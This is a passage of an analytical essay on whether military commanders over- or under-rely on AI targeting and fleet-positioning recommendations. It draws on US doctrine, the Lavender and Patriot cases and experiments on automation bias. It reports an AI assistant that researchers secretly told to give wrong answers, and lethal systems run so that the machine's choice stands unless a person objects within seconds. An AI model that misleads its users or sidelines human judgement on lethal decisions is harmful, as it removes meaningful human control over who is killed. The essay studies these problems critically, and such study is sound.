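# Commanders' trust in AI recommendations for targeting and fleet positioning, and the presentation of ethical decision points

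## What commanders decide, what the systems supply, and what calibrated trust means

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, targets or plans, which a human may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to find possible targets in drone footage and intercepted communications, match weapons to targets, estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, and compare plans for moving ships and aircraft. Well-known examples are the Maven Smart System in the United States and Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Formally, a human commander makes the final decision. Researchers and officers disagree about whether commanders rely on the software more or less than its accuracy warrants, and whether it should alert them to decisions that carry moral weight.

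Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that militaries have used computerised aids in decisions on force for decades, for instance to detect objects in the sky for air defence, or to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Those older programs follow fixed rules, while many newer ones use machine learning to build their own rules from examples. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel with added observations by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that a rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input, so an officer can predict and explain it. A machine-learning system might identify a missile by how closely an object resembles those labelled "missile" in its training data, and it can fail in ways that no tester anticipated. Nadibaidze and her co-authors also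 distrust the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, when in many instances, they argue, it seems to reduce the human's role.

### One target through the cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the latest public American targeting doctrine. It divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. Staffs may work on several phases at once.

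Suppose a commander wants to stop rocket fire on friendly airfields, and drone footage shows lorries stopping at night at a warehouse on the edge of a town. From the first phase, the staff already have the commander's priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and the names of anyone else who may validate one. In the second phase, an analyst nominates the warehouse, and the staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational and legal material about it. When the folder meets a set standard, they add the warehouse to a list of candidate targets.

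The commander can then ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target by checking that the warehouse is used as the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional and reserve it for targets that an analyst could easily mischaracterise or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies express doubt. A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the warehouse passes, the staff enter it on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if a limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

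The no-strike list names protected objects, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies of countries outside the conflict. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the commander of US forces in the region approves the list. If the enemy has turned a listed school into a rocket store, the staff must ask for its removal from the list before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on it. Attacking a listed object is not always illegal, however, because an object may be listed for policy reasons. Germany recorded a reservation on this point in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). A program can match coordinates against the list, but someone still has to look up why the object is listed.

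In the third phase, planners choose a weapon for the warehouse and estimate the damage around it. The 2015 instruction, since replaced by a 2024 version, sets out five levels of collateral damage estimation, from an initial analysis to a casualty analysis that uses population density tables. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) qualify analysts for this work in a five-day course of about 40 hours, 12 of them practical exercises. A change in the 2015 text made clear that people other than the damage analyst are mainly responsible for confirming what the target is. This matters a good deal for reliance on software, because the estimate of harm to a clinic down the road assumes that the warehouse is a rocket store, and estimating the harm would not reveal an error in that identification.

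The Joint Chiefs want commanders at every level to consult the legal adviser, whom US forces call the staff judge advocate, early. The adviser's role is not confined to a single step in this sequence. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold for the theatre of war, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

In the fourth phase, the commander hears a briefing on a ranked list of targets and may approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. The warehouse may be one of many entries on the list. Commanders relied on other people's summaries long before those people used machine learning, so a study of trust in software has to use that practice as its baseline, rather than an officer who reads every folder. In the fifth phase, planners and crews confirm that the target is still at the location given in its folder and has not changed. If it is no longer a lawful objective,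 they must cancel or suspend the attack. The sixth phase is an assessment of the result.

Staff handle unexpected targets through a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current day's operations. The same general standards apply, but staff may know less about the target when they strike it.

Decision-support systems can be used at nearly all of these steps. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, finds them particularly in target development, capabilities analysis and execution. For the warehouse, image-recognition software might pick out the lorries in weeks of footage and nominate the building. Another program might propose a bomb and draw its blast radius, and a third might compare live video with the folder during the mission. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed all such automation as decision support. They encouraged commanders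 to automate steps where possible, but cautioned them against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

The Pentagon has revised the doctrine twice since then, in September 2024 and April 2026, without publishing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, based on a review of the newest text, reports that humans initiate actions in current practice, but that the doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Mail.ru, a Russian portal relaying the story, adds that the document urges forces to avoid excessive dependence on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That does not strictly conflict with the doctrine, because the official was speaking of present systems and the doctrine describes AI initiating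 actions only in future ones.

### The rules that the commander applies

Four terms recur at each of these checks. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school that soldiers occupy can therefore become a military objective, and may cease to be one when they leave.

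Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. The rule is in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Whether an attack complies depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone does not prove a breach or compliance.

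Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing means that do less harm, giving a warning unless the attack depends on surprise, and stopping when the facts change. Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority on when and within what limits forces may start or continue combat. They reflect policy as well as law, so they can forbid actions the law would allow.

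The ICRC insists that humans must make the legal determinations and remain answerable for them. It accepts that they may consult software, which may even help them meet the duty to assess all the information available. But it thinks that basing a legal judgement on a single system's output would probably fall short of that duty. Dorsey has a related worry that commanders will come to treat proportionality as a calculation. A program can estimate expected deaths, but there is no common unit for comparing four deaths with the silencing of a rocket battery.

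### A plan that positions ships

Much of the planning that goes into placing a fleet happens before anyone selects a target. An admiral with six escort ships might have to watch a strait, guard an aircraft carrier and protect merchant traffic. The staff develop several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission. They test each one against what the enemy might do and compare the results for risk, time and fuel. The admiral picks one, perhaps with changes, and the staff write the orders.

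Software can merge radar and satellite tracks into one picture, calculate which ship could reach which station by dawn, predict the enemy's moves and rank the options. Some of these results can be trusted much more than others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as a frigate's arrival time, from predictions about people. There are no accurate models and few directly observed data for predicting what a hostile submarine captain will do, and no software can remove all of the uncertainty. Data about war are scarce in any case. A single score for a course of action combines the arrival time with the guess about the captain, so an admiral who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it depends on each.

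### Ethical decision points

An ethical decision point is a step in planning or targeting at which a responsible person must choose between competing values or legal duties. Many steps, such as converting coordinates or checking a fuel load, require accuracy but no such choice, even though a mistake may kill people. The following cases are ethical decision points.

The first case is a strike near the civilian harm limit. Commanders have often worked under a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and they need approval from higher up if the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds it. Suppose the limit is five and the estimate for the warehouse is four. The commander doesn't need higher approval under this rule, but must still judge whether four deaths would be excessive, which depends on how much the rockets in the warehouse are worth to the enemy that week. Even one death would be too many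 for a trivial gain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise refuse to let a numerical process alone settle whether to authorise a strike. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, however, told Defense Daily that cut-off values are critical because they force a conversation about which civilian casualties are acceptable. The estimate of four also has a margin of error, and the true figure could easily be above the limit.

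The second case is an identification that rests on old intelligence. Three weeks ago a drone filmed soldiers carrying radios into a house, and today the system recommends the house as a command post, with high confidence. If the soldiers have left, the house may again be a civilian object. The commander can order another look and perhaps lose the target, or strike on the existing intelligence. Planned targets are more prone to this problem than one might expect. In a reservation to the NATO doctrine, Italy held that only dynamic targeting, the quick sequence for unexpected targets, always requires positive identification in the execution phase. Under that interpretation, the identification of a planned target may well date from an earlier phase.

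The third involves no attack. The software recommends moving two frigates from a shipping lane to the carrier's screen, which leaves a group of merchant vessels without protection. Proportionality does not apply because the rule governs attacks, but the admiral is still exposing civilian crews to danger to reduce a danger to the fleet. The ranking of options accounts for those crews only if somebody gave them a weight when designing it. If nobody did, the plan can rank first without showing the admiral that it makes this trade-off.

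A flag is a notice the system uses to mark an ethical decision point for the commander or staff. Showing flags without overwhelming the people who read them is a separate design problem.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, roughly the confidence that a recommendation is right. Reliance is whether a person follows, checks or rejects the recommendation. The two often go together, but not always. Captains may approve a recommendation from a system they distrust because an answer is due in two minutes, or check every item from a system they trust because standing orders require it. Asking participants in an experiment how much they trust a machine therefore measures something different from counting how often they follow it.

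Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. The ICRC also calls it "over trust", though the example of the captain with two minutes to spare shows that this term is a little too simple. Automation bias leads to an error of commission when someone acts on a wrong recommendation, for example when a commander approves a strike on a bakery that the software has classified as a depot. It leads to an error of omission when someone fails to act or notice something because the system gave no alert, for example when nobody looks for a clinic near the depot because no warning appeared on the screen. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which someone rejects a machine's recommendation even though its record warrants following it.

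For any single recommendation there are four possible outcomes.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The commander follows it** | Correct acceptance | Error of commission |
| **The commander rejects it** | Lost opportunity, and algorithm aversion if the record warranted following | Correct rejection |

The table has no cell for errors of omission because they begin when the system makes no recommendation. A single outcome also cannot show that a commander is biased. A commander who follows advice that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes strike the wrong target without having relied on the advice too much, and one who rejects all advice will sometimes be right. Bias can be identified only by comparing, over many cases, how often people follow a system with how often they should.

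Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability in the kind of case at hand. The kind of case matters because an overall accuracy figure can hide large differences in reliability. A system might make 100 recommendations, each identifying an object as military. Eighty concern open ground, where the system is right 95 per cent of the time, and 20 concern cities, where it is right 60 per cent of the time. That gives 76 correct identifications in the open and 12 in cities, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 88 per cent accuracy.

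A commander who gives every recommendation 88 per cent confidence matches the overall record, but trusts the system 28 points too much in cities and 7 points too little in the open. The cities account for a fifth of the recommendations but 8 of the 12 wrong ones. If the staff have time to check 20 recommendations thoroughly, they can expect to catch two or three wrong ones by choosing at random, whereas checking the 20 from the cities would catch eight.

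The effect of this mistaken confidence on decisions depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is right, *c* the harm from following a wrong one and *b* the harm from rejecting a right one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*c* from following and *pb* from rejecting, so following is better when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a wrong strike does four times as much harm as a missed target, the threshold is 80 per cent. A commander who believes that recommendations are 88 per cent reliable everywhere then follows all 100, including the 8 wrong ones in cities. Knowing the separate figures, the same commander would have rejected the city recommendations, giving up 12 right ones to avoid 8 wrong ones, which does less harm overall.

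Now put the cost of a wrong strike at nine times that of a missed target. The threshold climbs to 90 per cent, and the commander who believes in 88 per cent rejects everything, throwing away 76 sound recommendations in the open. The same false belief has produced over-reliance in one case and under-reliance in the other. (The ratio is only a way of seeing how belief turns into action. It is no legal test, and a real commander can often delay and check instead of choosing at once.)

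An overall figure also goes out of date when the fighting moves. If 80 of the next 100 recommendations concern cities and 20 concern open ground, the system will be right 67 times, even though the system itself has not changed. CSET lists such shifts of context among the main reasons AI systems fail in use. A commander can allow for the shift only if someone has kept separate scores for cities and open ground, and scoring requires someone to find out later what each target really was. This is sometimes possible for identifications, but no later discovery can show in the same way that a judgement of proportionality was right. A rate like 88 per cent can therefore describe how well a system identifies objects, but not how well it judges proportionality.

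People who study these systems disagree about where reliance most often goes wrong. Some think commanders approve recommendations too readily, so that a tired or hurried officer approves whatever the software recommends. Others think commanders reject recommendations too readily, and that people die unnecessarily when commanders discard advice better than their own judgement. Still others think the commander's attitude matters less than either group supposes, because the software's speed and its selection of what to show largely determine the decision before the commander looks at the screen.

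## The case that commanders approve too readily

People who think commanders approve AI recommendations too readily base this view on ordinary features of the work, each of which makes a commander a little less likely to check a recommendation. They don't assume that officers are lazy or callous.

Checking a nominated target takes much more effort than approving it, which takes a second. Suppose a thorough check takes half an hour. An officer with 100 nominations then needs 50 hours to check them all, and if the system is right 88 times in 100, 44 of those hours only confirm its recommendations.

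A more reliable system can also leave its user less ready for its failures, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare. After checking forty sound target folders in a row, a person expects the forty-first to be sound too.

Time pressure removes any remaining chance to check a recommendation. Software can find possible targets much faster than an analyst reviewing photographs, but people read intelligence reports no faster than before. An officer who doubts a recommendation usually wants a reason before rejecting it, and looking for one takes minutes longer than approving the recommendation.

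Many people also share the decision, from the analyst who nominates a target to the commander who signs. Each can assume that someone else checked properly, and the software gives them one more thing to rely on. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a weapon's interface can become a "moral buffer" that distances people from their actions and lets them feel less responsible for the result. She cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a supposed scientist told people to give electric shocks to a "learner". When the learner was in sight, 70 per cent refused, but only 35 per cent refused when the learner was remote. A commander at a screen is usually remote from the target in the same way. However, Milgram's subjects were obeying a person, and Cummings thought the effect was likely to extend to computers but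 did not measure it.

These premises give good reason to expect that people will check less, but not that they will check too little. An officer who stops opening every folder because the system keeps proving right may be well calibrated. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but she also describes a case where deference is correct. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Proving over-reliance requires cases where the system was wrong and the person followed it even though better evidence was available to them.

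### What the flight simulators showed

Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment by psychologists working with NASA in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The psychologists deliberately made the aid stay silent on six of 100 events and give a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

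Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Only one person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Cummings, describing what looks like the same experiment, writes that 39 of 40 subjects committed errors of commission and that they almost always followed incorrect directives. The first figure counts anyone who followed even one wrong instruction. The average student followed about two-thirds of them, so "almost always" overstates a rate that is still high.

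The students trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted. On average they guessed that its instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. They still relied on it in the cases where they should not have.

The aid still did more good than harm by a simple count. Its users handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for the students without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, its users got 83.03 correct and the others 71.85. By subtraction, on the twelve events where it failed, its users got about 5.6 correct and the others 11.8. The aid was worth having if all mistakes were equally serious, but the students would have done better without it if a mistake on those twelve events was twice as serious as one on the other 88. The same could well be true of a targeting staff, because a wrong strike may do far more harm than a missed target.

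Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the aid missed and to follow its wrong directives. This bears on targeting, which involves a long chain of people, though a crew of two at one console is much simpler than a staff in which a lawyer and an intelligence agency look at different parts of the target folder.

The evidence on accountability is less consistent. Cummings cites an experiment in which people who had to justify their performance in simulated flights made fewer errors of both kinds. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also imposed accountability on pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, but found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and err less. However, the researchers found that pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely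 to report feeling accountable. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there, so an officer who sincerely recalls checking a target may be mistaken.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that, unlike those above, asked participants to make simulated decisions about killing. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph was marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile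 or withdraw.

Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing would not seem a safe choice. The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact it could not process them, and it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, regardless of who was right.

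| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answers. The robot's physical form made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a wall, and in the second experiment a plain machine that displayed its assessments in a text box led participants to change 65.1 per cent of identifications. That makes the result more relevant to military software, which mostly displays text and symbols on a screen.

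It is harder to say whether the participants behaved unreasonably. They never learned which of their answers were right. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100, and in the first experiment those who changed their answers had started at 49, compared with 66 for those who kept them. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Changing an answer was sensible given those beliefs, but the beliefs themselves were the problem, since nothing had shown the participants that the robot was any good. If someone is right 72 per cent of the time and a robot disagrees at random, they should expect the robot to be right in only 28 per cent of the disagreements, because it can be right only when they are wrong.

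Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants reversed a judgment of "enemy" more readily than a judgment of "civilian". They suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm better than bad advice to hold back. If officers behave the same way, unreliable software would still cause many lost targets and many wrongful strikes, but the ratio of lost targets to wrongful strikes would be higher than the headline figures imply.

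The researchers say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that people defer to a machine of unknown quality even when they take the stakes seriously, but not how often trained staff would do so. A targeting officer should be less deferential than the participants, because the officer may know the system's record and can often ask for another look at the building, whereas the participants had only their memory of a picture they had seen for two-thirds of a second.

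Other differences work in the opposite direction. An officer may be tired, have far more than 12 decisions to make, and have seen the software be mostly right for months. The feedback may also be poor or misleading. Holbrook and colleagues note that accuracy is hard to judge when a force assumes that the people it kills were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. These experiments don't show which differences matter more. The experiments at West Point and in Israel, which support the opposing case, tested people more like the officers in question.

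### Wrong answers against the clock

Holbrook's participants could not check the robot, but those in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, could work out the answers for themselves. They answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but simple arithmetic shows that it costs five. An AI assistant appeared beside each question, and participants could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

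In the first study 359 people took part in person, about a third of them without the assistant. Participants with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Participants without the assistant got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right on questions where the assistant was right and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong. Access to the assistant also raised confidence by almost 12 points, even though about half its answers were false.

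This study is closer to automation bias in the strict sense, because participants could have found the error by working through the problem on paper. It is further from war in most other ways. It involved no deaths and no chain of command, and its puzzles were chosen because intuition fails on them. The assistant was also wrong far more often than any system a competent force would keep in service. People who had used a mostly reliable assistant for months might check less than these participants did, but the study did not follow anyone over time.

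The second study, with 485 people, tested the premise about time pressure by giving one group 30 seconds for each question and the other no limit. Gupta (2026) applied the result to military AI in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, and wrote that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI rather than overriding it. The study does report an odds ratio of 3.19, but the margin of error runs from 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 9.88. The figure also has a narrower meaning than the article suggests.

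For cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave recorded whether the person followed the advice, rejected it and answered correctly, or rejected it and still answered incorrectly. The tripled odds compare following only with *successful* rejection. Under the time limit, successful rejections fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 per cent, while failed ones rose by about 8, to 13.8 per cent. The rate of following wrong advice changed little, from 74.6 per cent without the limit to 72.3 per cent with it. People followed *correct* advice less often with the limit (67.4 per cent) than without it (80.3 per cent).

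The time limit mostly left people who distrusted the assistant unable to work out the answer for themselves, and did not clearly make people accept more bad advice. For a commander, this danger is slightly different from the one in the premise, which usually covers only the effect of a deadline on checking. A deadline also weakens unaided judgement, which complicates the case against relying on software in a hurry. The limit cut the accuracy of unaided answers from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the limit, people who used the assistant at least twice scored 71.3 per cent when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. On those figures, an assistant would have to be right only about 35 per cent of the time to beat unaided answers under the limit, compared with about 44 per cent without the limit. The comparison is rough because people chose how often to use the assistant.

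In a third study, when people were paid for each right answer and given immediate feedback, the rate at which they rejected wrong advice rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, but the majority still followed it. Officers choosing targets seldom get such feedback, immediately or later.

### Patriot, Lavender and the artillery targeter

Unlike the experiments, evidence from operations involves trained personnel and real weapons, but it has no control group. An officer who approves a wrong recommendation may have neglected to check it, or may have had no real chance to do so because of an order, a default setting or a deadline. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can obscure such differences and lead organisations to the wrong remedy, since training and new procedures do not address every cause.

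The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system used management by exception, in which the machine's solution stands unless a person objects. Cummings, drawing on a report by the army's air defence command, writes that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training in a very complex system.

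Under such an arrangement, a crew can "approve" an attack by doing nothing. Ten seconds with an unreliable display is hardly a chance to check, so the shootdowns are weak evidence that individuals were biased and much better evidence that the army had built and staffed a system in which the crew's judgement could do little. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* takes a similar view of the Patriot, comparing it with the US Navy's Aegis system under a heading about organisational policies and procedures. Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) use an Army Research Laboratory review of the incidents to illustrate wider myths about automation, and they caution that the case is not a one-off. None of this rules out bias in the crews, because a crew would have let the ten seconds run out whether it trusted the computer too much or could not make sense of the screen.

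Cummings discusses the Patriot alongside the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Investigators found nothing wrong with the ship's software or hardware. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away, partly because the display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, and they had to work that out by comparing readings from different moments. The display and human judgement both failed, but the crew were not following a wrong recommendation, so the case should not count as evidence of over-reliance.

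The accusation against Lavender is the most serious of the three. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

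The Israeli military denied this. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Later in 2024 the Washington Post reported that Lavender gave people a percentage score for how likely they were to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the military's description. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and the rules the military described would rule out approvals that fast if officers followed them.

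If Abraham's sources are right, the 20 seconds are still not simple evidence of automation bias. The sources said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Officers who spent 20 seconds on a name were doing what the army allowed, and the superiors who saw the measured error rate and accepted it made the decisive choice. By the threshold in the previous section, approving every name at 90 per cent accuracy makes sense only to someone who counts a wrongly chosen target as less than nine times as bad as a missed militant, and who ignores anybody killed alongside the target. That would be a judgement about the value of lives, and better-calibrated trust in the software would not correct it. It would also be hard to reconcile with the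 duty to do everything feasible to verify each target, which an average for the whole list cannot satisfy.

The account that best fits individual bias is also the thinnest. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays a story from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on the Maven programme, about a US Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came to trust it. Eventually he was clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had picked them. The story mentions no order or countdown. His checking seems to have faded as his confidence grew, as the premise about vigilance predicts.

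But GZERO Media gives no date or place, and does not say whether his instructions or the software's settings encouraged him to accept. His click may have authorised very little, since an early "accept" might only have sent the item to the next person in the targeting sequence. That would be less alarming if the next person looked harder than he did, but more alarming if they assumed from his click that somebody had checked. It also matters how often the machine was right. If 99 of every 100 items he accepted were sound, he may have had good reason to start trusting it. If many were wrong and looking at the footage would have revealed the errors, he was making the same mistake as Skitka's students.

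## The case that commanders reject too readily

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that scholars have repeated the warning about rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although nobody yet knows whether it holds in practice. In his view, they overlook research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when a mistake could do serious harm. Bombing a building is clearly such a case, so this research suggests that officers would be wary rather than compliant.

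Officers could have good reasons to be wary of software. They can ask an analyst where a report came from and hold the analyst accountable for a bad one, whereas software cannot be held accountable and shows its sources only if designed to. But high stakes do not give officers more time to check a recommendation, so the stakes might affect how much they trust software more than how much they rely on it.

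Shereshevsky worked with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, a political scientist at Haifa, to investigate whether decision-makers would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or rely more on human analysts because of AI's limitations and gaps in accountability. The University of Haifa describes the project in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

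### A replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Participants decided whether to approve possible strikes. Some received their intelligence from the system and others from human intelligence officers. Some of the strikes involved high collateral damage.

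Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when the collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. His essay and the paper's abstract give the direction of the difference but not its size. The abstract calls the evidence of aversion strong, but a statistically clear difference can still be too small to matter much to a targeting staff.

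The researchers also gave some participants more detailed information about the intelligence. Schneier reprinted the abstract in his blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). A reader there, citing the paper's figures and tables, writes that each strike in the second experiment came with three points of source data. According to Shereshevsky, the added detail eliminated the gap between the two sources. In the abstract, the researchers claim only that explanatory features reduced aversion.

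On either account, the participants do not seem to have objected to machines as such. They may have objected to receiving a conclusion without reasons, and it's fair to assume that an intelligence officer has reasons even when they are not stated. However, the gap could also have closed because seeing the source data made participants more doubtful of the human officers, without making them any more willing to approve the software's recommendations. Only the approval rates for each source, with and without the data, would show which happened.

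The experiments compare reliance on software with reliance on people, but whether reliance on software counts as automation bias or algorithm aversion depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose 60 of every 100 proposed strikes are sound, and personnel approve 85 when analysts propose them and 75 when software does. They are warier of the software but still approve at least 15 unsound strikes on its advice. The gap would look like algorithm aversion, even though the personnel were relying too much on both sources. The Israeli result is therefore good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine *because* it is a machine, but weaker evidence that they don't defer too much.

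The result also seems to conflict with the testimony about Lavender, which came from officers in the same army. Another reader of Schneier's blog noticed this and wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. That is possible, but the army's endorsement of Lavender could also explain the difference. The officers who described approving names in 20 seconds said the army had checked a sample and then allowed them to adopt the lists. A soldier who would be wary of a program when deciding alone may well follow it after a superior has vouched for it.

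### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Experiments on accuracy need a task with a right answer, such as aircraft identification, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. The last five were harder than the first five.

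After each answer, a supposed team member offered a recommendation. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still going through that process. They decided at random whether the recommendation would be right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

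Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice, and they did not shun the algorithm. They changed their answers more often for the algorithm than for the human analyst when the adviser was still in training, but more often for the analyst when the adviser had been extensively tested. Among people with perfect practice scores, a well-tested analyst prompted changes about 24 per cent of the time and a well-tested algorithm about 20 per cent. This slightly resembles the Israeli preference for human sources, but the gap is only about four points and the task involved no civilian deaths.

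Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. When an algorithm gave the advice, they estimated a 20 per cent chance that people at the bottom of the index would change their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those further up and 16 per cent for those at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this view, beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and those with the most knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

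These rates don't establish all of that. The most knowledgeable people changed fewer answers than the beginners, so if a low rate is a sign of aversion, the experts were more averse. The accuracy of the changes is better evidence. Among people with poor practice scores, about half of the changes that those at the bottom of the index made on an algorithm's advice were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn counted only changes that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, so keeping an answer that the adviser agreed with did not affect these figures.

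It is also unclear how much participants should have relied on the advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, hardly better than guessing, and people who do that badly at a task should usually welcome help. But the researchers made recommendations right or wrong at random, so the advice was no better than guessing either, and participants had no way of discovering this.

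### West Point cadets and wrong advice

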